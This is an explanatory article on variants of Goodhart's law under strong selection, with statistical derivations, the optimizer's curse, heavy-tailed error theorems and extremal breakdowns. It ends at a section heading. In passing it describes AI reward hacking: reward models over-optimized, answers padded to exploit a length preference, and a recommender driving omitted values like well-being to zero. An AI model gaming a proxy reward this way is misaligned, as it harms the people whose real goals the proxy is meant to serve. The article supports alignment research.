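# Regressional, extremal and adversarial Goodhart effects under strong optimization

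## Goals, proxies and the ways selection can mislead

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people use it to choose or control. The economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 about monetary policy, and writers on education, public administration and machine learning have since taken it up. People use the name for several kinds of failure, which vary in how much damage they do and what remedies they need. The differences matter most under strong selection, when someone searches a very large number of options for the highest score.

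Suppose a basketball coach has to pick players and knows only their heights. Height is a reasonable stand-in for skill, since taller people tend to play better and height itself helps. In *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, the researcher Scott Garrabrant used height and basketball to illustrate four ways a stand-in can fail.

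A basketball coach who simply picks the tallest candidates will get decent players but probably not the best ones. Much of what makes a good player has nothing to do with height, so selecting for height favours people whose height overstates their skill. The best player at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 m), and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not have been as good. Among ordinary players, greater height goes with greater skill, but this relationship can fail at extreme heights. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m), owed his height to a pituitary disorder, wore leg braces and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

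Garrabrant's other two cases involve people who act on the proxy. In the first, someone who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players are tall and take up the sport, which doesn't add height. Here skill is the proxy and height is the goal. A coach who put the team in thick-soled shoes would make the same mistake with height as the proxy and skill as the goal. In the second, players who know that scouts look for height can lie about theirs.

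### From Goodhart's remark to four variants

Goodhart later recalled the origin of the law in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law*, reposted online in 2018. In the early 1970s central banks began to pursue low inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each bank tended to pick the monetary aggregate (a measure of the money in an economy) that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened some of them anyway, but Goodhart noticed that the breakdown was worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line". The paper behind the remark, which he reprinted in *Problems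 of Monetary Management* (1984), dealt with Britain's troubled experience after a change of monetary policy in 1971. In 1997 Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form, that a measure is no longer a good measure once it becomes a target.

Goodhart explained the pattern mostly by incentives, because people under control adjust their behaviour to the target and the authorities want to be able to report success. He returned to this theme in Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, which models prediction formulas whose inputs people manipulate, at a known cost, after the formula has been fitted to clean data. Yet some of the 1975 pattern would have appeared even if nobody had reacted. Each bank picked the aggregate with the best record up to that date, and the best record among several is usually due partly to luck, which does not carry forward. The original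 case therefore probably involved at least two effects.

Garrabrant separated them in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which listed "at least" four mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, then worked the list out in more detail. In short form the four are:

- Regressional: whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for the gap between the proxy and the goal.
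- Extremal: options with extreme proxy values may be so unlike ordinary ones that the relation seen among ordinary ones fails.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but pushing up the proxy does not push up the goal.
- Adversarial: use of a proxy gives other agents a reason to attach their own goals to high scores, which breaks the link to the chooser's goal.

Manheim and Garrabrant stress that these effects often occur together. The regressional and extremal effects need only selection, while the causal effect also needs an intervention by the chooser, and the adversarial effect needs a second agent with its own aims. Garrabrant took the adversarial mechanism to be the main one behind Goodhart's original remark. "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" (2018) is more careful, and notes that none of the older laws had a formal statement, so the categories do not map neatly onto them.

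### True value, proxy and error

The true value, V, is what the chooser wants, and the proxy, U, is the measure the chooser uses. Some papers use G, or "gold reward", for V and M for U. The error is the difference between them, X = U − V, so U = V + X. This subtraction only makes sense if the proxy and the value share a scale. Height is measured in centimetres and skill is not, so one would first convert height into a score whose average among players of a given skill equals that skill.

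Writing U = V + X assumes nothing about the world, because any two quantities on the same scale have a difference. Adding that X is independent of V is a substantive claim, since it means that knowing an option's true value would tell you nothing about its error. Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas use this set-up in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, but concede that X may be an artificial thing to single out and that independence is a strong assumption that real cases violate.

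The reference distribution is the distribution of options before any selection, such as everyone who tries out for a team. The baseline is the average V under that distribution, which is the expected V of a random pick. The fitted region is the set of options for which someone has observed how the proxy and value relate, such as the players the coach has both measured and watched.

Selection can be modeled in two ways. In the first, the chooser sets a threshold t, accepts every option with U ≥ t, and picks among the accepted ones at random. The average true value of the accepted options is then E[V | U ≥ t]. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) suggest in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this could describe an agent that takes any action it finds good enough. In the second model, best-of-n, the chooser draws n options from the reference distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.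 Raising t or n makes selection stronger. With n = 1, or a threshold so low that everything passes, the result is the same as the baseline. The winner of 1,000 draws is, on average, in about the top 0.1% of the reference distribution, so best-of-1,000 behaves much like a threshold that admits one option in a thousand.

Best-of-n is also a practical method in machine learning. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had a language model write n responses to a prompt and kept the one scored highest by a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. To avoid the cost of human judges, they treated one large reward model's scores as the true ones and trained smaller reward models on its labels as proxies. They tested n up to 60,000 and shifted all scores so that the starting model's average was zero.

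### The causal variant

The causal variant arises when someone acts on the proxy itself. If the goal V causes the proxy U, or some third factor causes both, the two will be correlated, but raising U by a route that bypasses V leaves V unchanged. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three forms by where the chooser intervenes. The chooser can act on the measure directly, as when a teacher alters grades, which makes them a worse measure of learning. The chooser can also fix a variable on the causal path between goal and measure, after which the two no longer move together at all. Or the chooser can act on a shared cause. For example, a teacher who drills general test-taking skills raises scores on two different tests, and the scores then track each other less closely because the remaining differences come from other factors. None of these forms requires a false belief. A planner could have an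 accurate model of wind speeds and still make it inaccurate by building so many windmills that the wind drops.

The causal variant disappears when the chooser only samples from options that already score high. Tall people whom a coach finds got their height in the usual way, so their height predicts their skill as well as height usually does. Garrabrant's example is choosing among algorithms by their results on test inputs, which does not change how any algorithm performs. Thresholds and best-of-n both work by sampling, so neither can produce the causal variant by itself. A chooser with a wrong causal picture can still do badly under sampling, but Manheim and Garrabrant class the result as a regressional or extremal effect. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* instead treats every Goodhart failure as a mistake about a causal diagram, and classes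 the causal variant as an error of structure and the extremal one as an error of function. That scheme suits a policymaker, whose every choice is an intervention, but it is less useful for pure sampling, where one can rule out the causal variant in advance.

### Light and heavy tails

How badly selection on a noisy proxy misleads depends heavily on how often the proxy's error takes extreme values. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Heavy-Tailed Distributions* contrasts human heights with financial returns. Heights have a light tail. The basketball player Sun Mingming is 2.32 m tall, but nobody among 8 billion people is 20 m tall. Daily returns on Amazon shares or Bitcoin have a heavy tail. Most are small, but occasionally one is far larger than a normal distribution would predict.

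A distribution is heavy-tailed if F̄(x), the probability of a value above x, shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(sx) · F̄(x) must grow without limit for every s > 0. On a bell curve, a value more than 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of also being above 5. If F̄(x) instead falls off as 1/x², a value above 4 units has a 64% chance of being above 5.

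The proxy score U is the sum of value and error, and how a very high score divides between them depends on their tails. If both have light tails, the score is likely to be part value and part error, much as two strangers whose heights add up to 4 m are probably both about 2 m tall. A heavy-tailed error, however, can account for almost the whole score. Wealth is heavy-tailed in this way, so if the wealth of two strangers adds up to a billion dollars, one of them almost certainly has nearly all of it.

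### Disappointment, waste and harm

"The proxy failed" can mean three things, each of which needs a different response. The examples below assume a baseline of 0 and a chosen option with a proxy score of 5.

| Outcome | What happens to the chosen options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointment | V is lower than U promised | V = 3 |
| Waste | V is no better than the baseline | V = 0 |
| Harm | V is below the baseline | V = −2 |

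Disappointment alone doesn't make the choice wrong. The option with V = 3 may well be the best available, in which case the chooser's only mistake is to expect 5. Waste means the search did no better than a random pick, and harm means it did worse. Gao and colleagues found that true reward rose and then fell as they selected harder. Just past the peak, further search lowers true reward, but the result still beats the baseline. This case falls between the first two rows.

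The literature uses other labels, which do not correspond to these. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for waste, in which expected V falls back to its level before training. A reader of the earlier post objected to the word "catastrophic" because ending up where you started is not very bad. A co-author replied that it echoed "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a network losing an old skill when it learns a new one, and that a company has a real problem if alignment training leaves its model no better than before. The reply is reasonable, because how bad waste is depends on how bad the baseline is.

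In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) compare the expected goal with its best and worst possible values instead of with the result of a random pick. In their "benign" case, the proxy stops being correlated with the goal among the options above the threshold, but the expected goal rises to its maximum. Their "weak" case covers any outcome in which the expected goal stays short of that maximum, so it can include a substantial gain over a random pick as well as wasted effort. In the "strong" case, the goal falls to its minimum, which is harm by any standard.

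### What noise in the data permits one to conclude

Suppose the error looks like pure noise on the fitted region. It averages zero at every level of V, its spread is constant, and no feature of the options predicts it. A strong search then returns options with higher proxy scores than nearly all those in that region. Which of the three outcomes can the chooser rule out?

If the error is independent of V everywhere, selection cannot do harm, because a higher true value can only improve an option's chance of passing the threshold. Whether selection can be wasted depends on the tails of the two distributions. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound as the threshold rises, and that when the error's tail is heavy and V's is sufficiently lighter, it falls back to the baseline. So the chooser needs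 information from outside the fitted region about the shape of the error's tail and assurance that independence still holds among the top scorers.

Both can fail in ways that ordinary data don't show. Wadlow was more than a dozen standard deviations taller than the average man, a height with practically zero probability under a bell curve fitted to other people, and the disorder that caused it also broke the link between height and skill. Another reader of the Kwa and Thomas post made a similar objection about independence. Smiling faces are normally a sign of happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world where lifelike replicas far outnumbered humans, and there is no reason to expect that discrepancy to behave like random noise. A larger check doesn't help much unless it is very large. If someone compares proxy and value on 1,000 random options and then picks the highest-scoring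 of 60,000, the check had only about one chance in sixty of including an option that scores as high as the one picked.

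## Regressional effect: selecting noise along with value

The regressional effect occurs whenever someone selects for high scores on an imperfect measure. In its exact form, the proxy is U = V + X, where the error X is independent of the true value V across every option the search might reach. Manheim and Garrabrant use this as their simplest model, with normally distributed error. An option can rank highly because V is high, X is high, or both, so the top options tend to have more of both than ordinary ones do. The relation between score and value stays the same however hard the chooser searches.

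A measure can be unbiased and still mislead in this way. If the error X averages zero, options with a true value of 2 have an average score of 2, which is what people usually mean by unbiased. But the chooser has to estimate the value from the score, and options with a score of 2 have an average true value below 2. Excellent options are rarer than ordinary ones, so a score of 2 comes more often from a worse option with a lucky error than from a better option with an unlucky one.

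### The shrinkage formula

Suppose that V and X both follow normal distributions with mean zero, and write Var(V) and Var(X) for their variances (the squares of their standard deviations). An option with score u has some true value v and therefore an error of u − v. Because value and error are independent, the probability density of that combination is proportional to

exp(−v² / 2Var(V)) · exp(−(u − v)² / 2Var(X)).

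The first factor makes extreme values unlikely and the second makes extreme errors unlikely. The exponents add up to a quadratic in v, so V is still normally distributed among options with score u, and its mean lies where the product is largest. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives v / Var(V) = (u − v) / Var(X), and solving for v gives

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

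Statisticians call the fraction a shrinkage factor. If the means are not zero, the formula applies to distances from the means.

With both variances equal to 1, the factor is one half, and U has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner of best-of-1,000 has an average score of about 4.6 and an average true value of about 2.3. For best-of-1,000,000, the averages are about 6.9 and 3.4. Sampling a thousand times as many candidates therefore raises the winner's average true value by a little over 1 and widens the gap between score and true value by the same amount.

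Selecting by V itself would have given an option worth 3.2 from the thousand and 4.9 from the million. Selecting by the noisy measure U gives 71% of that value in both cases, matching the 0.71 correlation between U and V. If the error's variance is 9 instead of 1, the correlation drops to 0.32, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 options has a score of about 10 and a true value of about 1.

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, Kwa and Thomas describe the same result geometrically. The joint distribution of score and value has elliptical contours, and the average V at each score follows a straight line that is flatter than the long axis of the ellipse. Kwa and Thomas write that such a proxy "is inefficient, but it's not doomed," because each extra unit of score brings the same extra true value on average, however high the score already is.

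### The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the disappointment in decision analysis and argued that the field did not appreciate it enough. The paper's simplest example, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three alternatives whose true values are all zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1 and picks the highest estimate. On average, the analyst expects 0.85 and gets 0. Each estimate is unbiased before the choice, and picking the largest introduces the bias. The bias grows with the number of alternatives, to about 1.5 with ten and 3.2 with a thousand.

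In this example the analyst loses nothing by the choice, because every alternative is worth the same. When the true values differ, the disappointment is smaller, since a clearly better alternative can come first without luck. In 2007, Smith and Winkler corrected some of their published figures for such cases because of a simulation error, but this pattern remained.

The winner's curse is the same effect in an auction. Several companies estimate what an oil field is worth, each with its own error, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win. *The Optimizer's Curse* cites a 1971 paper on competitive bidding by Capen, Clapp and Campbell. Unlike the analyst, the winner has to pay, so its real goal is value minus price, and the price contains the error. A company that bids its full estimate gains V − U = −X. It tends to win when X is high, so on average it would have done better to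 stay out.

Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to combine each estimate with what the analyst knew beforehand about such alternatives, an approach they call "disciplined skepticism". In the normal case, this adjustment is the shrinkage formula. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the term "optimizer's curse" to their paper and compares the paper with an article the blogger co-wrote and published a year later. Both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the spread of true values from the whole set of estimates. In the simplest version, an analyst who knows the error's variance subtracts it from the variance of the scores to get Var(V).

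Shrinking every score by the same factor corrects the estimate of the winner's value but doesn't change which option wins, because the ranking stays the same. The winner of 1,000 draws now has a score of 2.3 instead of 4.6, and its expected true value is still 2.3. The adjustment changes the decision only when some options have noisier scores than others. For example, if Var(V) = 1, an option with a score of 5 and an error variance of 4 has a shrinkage factor of 1/5 and an expected value of 1. An option with a score of 3 and an error variance of 0.5 has a shrinkage factor of 2/3 and an expected value of 2, so it is the better choice despite its lower score.

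Someone who doesn't know the variances can measure the winner again. If the second error is independent of the first, the new score is an unbiased estimate of the winner's true value, because it played no part in the selection. Machine-learning researchers hold back test data for this reason.

### Why independent error cannot do harm

Disappointment is compatible with a good choice. To see whether independent error can also make the choice worse than a random pick, consider a chooser who accepts every option with U ≥ t. An option with true value v passes if its error is at least t − v, so its chance of passing is P(X ≥ t − v). This chance never falls as v rises, because a better option needs less luck. By Bayes' rule, the density of V among the accepted options is its old density f(v) multiplied by that chance and rescaled:

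f(v) · P(X ≥ t − v) / P(U ≥ t).

Now pick any level s, and let p be the share of all options with V ≥ s. Every option at or above s has at least as good a chance of passing as every option below it. If A is the average chance in the upper group and B the average in the lower group, then A ≥ B, and the upper group's share of the accepted options is

pA / (pA + (1 − p)B) ≥ p.

This holds for every s, so selection either shifts the whole distribution of V upwards or leaves it unchanged. The average therefore cannot fall below the baseline, and the share of very bad options cannot rise. Kwa and Thomas set the inequality for the average as an exercise in *When is Goodhart catastrophic* and concluded that, under independence, a selected plan is on average no worse than a random one.

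The proof assumes nothing about the shape of either distribution. The error can be enormous and have a large average, as long as it is independent of V. The same result holds for best-of-n, because an option with a higher true value is at least as likely to beat its n − 1 rivals. It also holds for any other rule under which a higher score never reduces an option's chance of acceptance. An individual pick can still be bad. With both variances equal to 1, the winner of 1,000 draws is worse than the average option about once in a thousand searches, compared with half the time for a random pick.

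Apart from independence, the result holds only if the reference distribution is fixed. If the coach announces a height rule and different people then turn up for trials, the old average no longer describes the pool, so the guarantee no longer applies. The result also covers only how selection compares with no selection, not whether strong selection can do worse than moderate selection.

### A rise and fall from noise alone

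It can, even with independent error. Let V be standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and suppose the measuring device reports V exactly, except that with probability 0.001 it adds 100 to the score. This fault is equally likely for good and bad options, so the error is independent of V. The table shows the options that pass each threshold.

| Threshold t | Share of accepted options with the fault | Expected V | Expected V without any faults |
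|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4% | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.1 | 4.2 |

The fault lets through one in a thousand options at every threshold in the table, but options that pass on merit get rarer as the threshold rises. About one in 44 options has a true value of at least 2, and only one in 32,000 has a true value of at least 4. At a threshold of 4, nearly all accepted options passed because of the fault, and these are ordinary options with an average V of about zero.

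Expected V stays near the baseline for thresholds between 5 and 95, then climbs again. Above a threshold of about 100, the fault alone can't lift an option over the threshold, so a faulty option must also have a high true value. Expected V is back at 2.4 at a threshold of 102 and then grows without limit, because this error can never exceed 100.

The dip in expected V is shallower with best-of-n selection than with a threshold. A threshold of 4 accepts about one option in 970 and gives an expected V of 0.1, while best-of-1,000 gives about 1.4, because 37% of samples of that size contain no faulty option and their winner is a good one. Expected V is about 2.3 with 100 draws and about 0.9 with 3,000. It rises again to about 2.5 with 100,000 draws, because the search then chooses among roughly a hundred faulty options by their true value.

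A decline like this requires a particular kind of error. With normal error, the chance that an error already above x also exceeds x + 1 falls as x rises, and the same holds for any other step size. When an error has this property, raising the threshold never lowers expected V. The faulty device's error lacks it, since an error above 1 is certain to be above 99 too. A chooser who sees true value fall with harder selection therefore cannot conclude that the error depends on V, because the error may be independent of V and only lack this property.

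### What the tails decide

Kwa and colleagues proved what happens to E[V | U ≥ t] as the threshold rises forever. Theorem 5 in their paper covers heavy-tailed error and has three conditions besides independence:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, meaning that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is very large alone. Lognormal and power-law distributions qualify.
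- The tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a linear factor. Formally, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero for some p > 1.

Under these conditions, expected V returns to the baseline. For example, when the error's tail falls off as 1/x², V meets the third condition if it is normally distributed or if its tail falls off as 1/x⁴.

This is because the error's tail determines how much the chance of passing depends on V. If the tail falls off as 1/x², an option with V = 1 is 49% more likely to pass a threshold of 10 than one with V = −1. This advantage shrinks to 4% at a threshold of 100 and 0.4% at 1,000. At high thresholds, two units of true value hardly affect the chance of passing, so the accepted options look more and more like a random sample. With standard normal error, the better option is about 600 million times more likely to pass at a threshold of 10, and its advantage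 grows as the threshold rises.

The proof splits the range of V into four regions. In the middle region, where V almost always lies, the error's tail is so flat that selection barely changes the distribution. Very low values have a negligible effect on the average because they are rare and would need an even larger error to pass. Cases where value and error are both moderately large also have a negligible effect, because under a heavy tail one huge error is likelier than two moderate contributions. The third condition is needed for the last region, where V is high enough to pass the threshold t with little or no help from the error. Such options may be a tiny share of those accepted, but each has a true value of about t or more, so together they can still raise the average. For example, if the error's tail falls off as 1/x² and V's as 1/x^2.5, the error dominates nearly every accepted option,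 but expected V still grows without limit as t increases.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives examples showing that the effect of strong selection depends heavily on how the tails of value V and error X compare. If V and X have the same heavy-tailed distribution, with density proportional to exp(−√|x|), a very high score is equally likely to be almost entirely value or almost entirely error. If V is then scaled down to half the size of X, expected V returns to zero as the threshold rises. In the paper's third example, where the tails differ slightly, expected V rises under mild selection and then falls under stronger selection, as it did with the faulty device. If V has a much heavier tail than X, high scores are nearly all value.

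Theorem 6 applies to error with a very light tail, where P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. Normal error meets this condition. If V has a finite mean and no upper limit, expected V then grows without bound as the threshold t rises, whatever the shape of V's tail. For any level c, an option with V of at least c + 1 can pass the threshold with an error at least one unit smaller than an option with V of c or less needs. Under the condition, the ratio of the first option's chance of passing to the second's grows without limit, so the share of accepted options with V at or below c goes to zero. Very negative values cannot hold the average down, because selection never makes them more common. Gao and colleagues had shown a special case in their work on reward models.

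Some light-tailed errors meet the conditions of neither theorem. Suppose the error follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that its chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), and V is standard normal. One more unit of V then multiplies an option's chance of passing by the same factor, e (about 2.7), at any high threshold. As the threshold rises, the distribution of V among accepted options approaches a normal distribution with mean 1, so even unlimited search raises average true value by only one standard deviation.

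*On Goodhart's Law, with an Application to Value Alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. It examines how the correlation between the two changes as selection gets stronger, and distinguishes over-optimization that is useless for the goal from over-optimization that harms it. However, a negative correlation among high scorers is weaker evidence of harm than it sounds. Among the options that the faulty device scores above 1, the correlation between U and V is already negative, because a few ordinary options have scores near 100. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 still improves the average true value from 1.5 to 2.3, and no threshold lowers it below the baseline.

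### Making the error's tail lighter

Kwa and Thomas had a practical case in mind. Suppose that people ask an AI system for plans for making AI safe and carry out the ones that human judges rate highest. V is a plan's quality and X is the judge's error. If the quality of plans is light-tailed, their result implies that a heavy-tailed rating error leaves the chosen plans no better than random ones. If quality is heavy-tailed, the error must not be much heavier. Nobody knows which of these holds, so they advise making the error light-tailed to be safe, although they also expect real rating errors to depend on quality. (The two open-source reward models that Kwa and colleagues later tested seemed to have light tails.)

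A reader of their post suggested averaging many independent ratings, which by the central limit theorem should smooth out a heavy tail, but doubted that truly independent ratings could be obtained, since human judges share many of their mistakes. Even with independent ratings, averaging only a few is a poor remedy for rare large errors. With two faulty devices instead of one, the average score contains an error of 50 about twice in a thousand times. At a threshold of 4, an error of 50 does as much damage as an error of 100 and is twice as common, so expected V falls from 0.13 to 0.07.

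The median works much better. With three independent devices, the median score is wrong only if at least two fail on the same option, which happens about three times in a million. Expected V at a threshold of 4 then rises to 3.9, close to the 4.2 of a perfect device. If each device's error has a tail that falls off as 1/x², the median's error has a tail that falls off as 1/x⁴, which is still heavy but makes large errors far rarer.

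### Why "catastrophic" refers to waste

The label "catastrophic Goodhart" in Theorem 5 could not refer to harm, because the theorem assumes that error and value are independent, which rules harm out. The co-author who defended the name by analogy with catastrophic forgetting explained that they assumed independence to study the regressional effect alone, and that earlier work had already formalized how optimizing for one goal can damage another. The co-authors found it more interesting that outcomes could be bad even without any conflict between error and value. Harm would have required some dependence between the two, and they could not think of a simple form for it. The same co-author nevertheless thought that the extremal effect was more important overall.

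The same reply argued that a random outcome can itself be a disaster, because a very capable AI system that acted at random might put the world irreversibly into a random state. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a series of posts on the online forum LessWrong, uses "catastrophic Goodhart" in a stronger sense, to mean extreme over-optimization that leads to human extinction. Independent noise cannot produce such an outcome unless the reference distribution already contains it, and even then selection would not make it more likely.

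### Whether plain noise counts as Goodhart's law

Some readers doubt that the regressional effect belongs in the taxonomy. In *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, the LessWrong user Grue_Slinky argues that Goodhart's law, in both Strathern's wording and Goodhart's own, describes a breakdown, which the regressional effect doesn't involve. Suppose a coach selects players by height, which is imperfectly correlated with skill. Suppose also that taller players are better on average at every height, and that none of the other effects is present. Height is then as good a guide among the tallest players as it was before the coach began to use it. The coach can't optimize perfectly for something that can't be measured perfectly, but that was already obvious. Grue_Slinky would reserve the name for failures that go beyond this irreducible error.

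For normal noise the objection is largely right. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, and under normal noise expected value remains a linear function of the score, however high the score. The correlation does weaken among the selected options. When value and noise have equal variances, it is 0.71 over all options but only about 0.25 among the top one in a thousand, so the score is little help in picking the best of them. Grue_Slinky mentions this drop but sets it aside, doubting that Garrabrant had it in mind. Manheim replied under the post that the 2018 paper had already drawn the connection to the tendency of two correlated quantities to reach their extremes in different cases, which Grue_Slinky concedes is not intuitive.

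The objection doesn't carry over to heavy-tailed noise, because it assumes that a higher score always means a higher expected value. With the faulty device, expected value rises with the score up to a threshold of about 2 and then falls. At 4 the measure is nearly worthless as a guide to V, although the error is still independent of V and nobody has reacted to the measure. Both usual wordings of Goodhart's law fit this case. A taxonomy without the regressional effect would have to put it in another category.

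The extremal effect is the obvious label for this case, but the chooser may not be able to tell from their own data whether it is the right one. Someone who tests the device on 1,000 random options has a 37% chance of seeing no fault. A tester who sees none would conclude that the score equals the true value, search a much larger pool, and find that the best scores belong to ordinary options. The tester would think that the relation seen in the fitted region had broken down at the extremes, while someone who knows the device would say that the relation never changed and the sample was too small to show it.

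## Extremal effect: when the relation breaks outside the data

With independent noise, a chooser who knows the average true value V at each score U can rely on that knowledge however hard they select. The extremal effect occurs when the chooser's estimate f(u) of this average, E[V | U = u], is accurate in the region where it was fitted but wrong at the scores that selection reaches.

Shrinkage doesn't solve this problem. A coach who knows that height overstates skill can discount tall players accordingly, but the discount is estimated from ordinary players and may be wrong for someone of Wadlow's height. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, compares the regressional effect to interpolation and the extremal effect to extrapolation. It adds that the extremal effect is harder to anticipate, because a weak search may show no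 sign of it.

### Omitted terms and changed processes

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of the effect. In one, model insufficiency, the same rule links proxy and value everywhere, but the chooser has fitted a simpler rule. A typical case is a low-degree polynomial that leaves out higher-degree terms because they are small in the data.

Suppose an option's true value is V = x − 0.02x³, where x is a single feature of the option. The chooser has seen options spread evenly between x = −2 and x = 2, and fits a straight line to them. The best fit is U = 0.952x, which stays within 0.07 of V over that range. If each observation of V has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a standard significance test on 1,000 observations will miss the cubic term about two times in three.

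| x | Proxy U | True value V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 3.81 | 2.72 |
| 6 | 5.71 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 7.62 | −2.24 |

True value peaks near x = 4.1 and is negative beyond about 7.1, while the proxy keeps rising. The departure from a straight line could also have increased true value. If the rule were V = x + 0.02x³, the observations would look almost the same, but the option at x = 8 would have a true value of about 18, more than twice what a straight line predicts.

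The failure can also be abrupt. A comment under *Constructing Goodhart*, a LessWrong post, suggests taking e^(−x²) as the goal and the first few terms of its Taylor series as the proxy. With three terms, the proxy is 1 − x² + x⁴/2, which differs from the goal by less than 0.003 when x is between −0.5 and 0.5. If the search stays between −1.41 and 1.41, the proxy and the goal are both highest at x = 0. If the search extends past √2 (about 1.41) in either direction, the proxy's maximum jumps to the edge of the search range. At x = 3, the proxy is 32.5 and the true value is about 0.0001.

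Reward models have the same problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes reward hacking as a shift into regions that the preference data constrain poorly. For example, a reward model may learn that people tend to prefer longer answers. That rule may work well for the answers people compared but poorly for a system that has learned to pad its answers.

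The other form Manheim and Garrabrant describe is change in regime, in which a different process takes over beyond some boundary. In their simple model, V = U + c when U is at most a, and V = U + d when U is above a. They give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they can handle, so wind damage has one relation to the readings below that speed and another at or above it. Similarly, wind speed changes with height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer (the lowest part of the atmosphere, which the ground affects directly).

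The two forms call for different remedies. An omitted term is small but not zero in the fitted region, so enough precise data from that region would reveal it. No amount of data from below the boundary a gives any information about d, so the chooser has to look beyond the boundary or know about the process from another source, as a doctor would know about pituitary disorders.

### A limit on what is possible

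Garrabrant's 2017 post gives an example where the relation fails although neither the proxy nor the value changes its behaviour. Let the proxy U and the true value V be standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, but suppose that options can exist only within distance 5 of the origin. In most of this disc, the average true value at score u is 0.8u. Dividing U by 0.8 gives the model of the previous section, with independent normal error of variance 0.56.

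The line V = 0.8U meets the edge of the disc at about U = 3.9, V = 3.1. Past that point, higher scores are only possible with lower true values, and the highest possible score, 5, has a true value of 0. The average V at a given score starts to fall slightly earlier, near U = 3.65, because the edge already excludes many of the options with high true values there. The table shows what happens to the winner of best-of-n.

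| Options sampled | Winner's average score | V predicted by the line | Winner's average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

The winner's true value is highest, at about 2.7, with roughly 10,000 options. A billion options therefore give a worse result than a thousand.

The edge barely changes ordinary statistics. It excludes about one in 5,000 of the options that an unlimited normal distribution would contain, which lowers the correlation from 0.8 to about 0.7995. Only about one option in 80,000 has a score above 3.9, so a random sample of 1,000 options has about a 1% chance of including one.

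Because the disc is symmetric, even unlimited search in this example only brings the chooser back to the baseline, which wastes the effort but does no harm. If the region of possible options were lopsided, its highest-scoring point could have a true value well below zero.

### When the proxy leaves out something valued

Limits on what is possible often come from limited resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose proxy includes only some of them. They assume that:

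- true value rises whenever any attribute rises and the others stay the same, and the proxy does likewise for the attributes it includes;
- every increase in an attribute also raises a cost, and total cost cannot exceed a fixed limit;
- each attribute has a lowest possible level;
- the machine keeps moving through affordable states until the proxy is as high as it can be.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level. Otherwise the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and increase the proxy further.

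They apply the model to a content recommendation system. The designer values ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose a chronological feed starts with levels of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and no attribute can fall below 0. If the system raises the first two equally at the expense of the other two, the total rises to 20 when all four reach 5. It then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach 0. Someone who studied only the early changes would conclude that the proxy works.

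A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either infeasible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes true value below any given level. The theorem doesn't establish how much optimization this takes. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) similarly separates the far stronger hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction from a forecast that optimization will actually go that far. It takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

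### How much the resource model assumes

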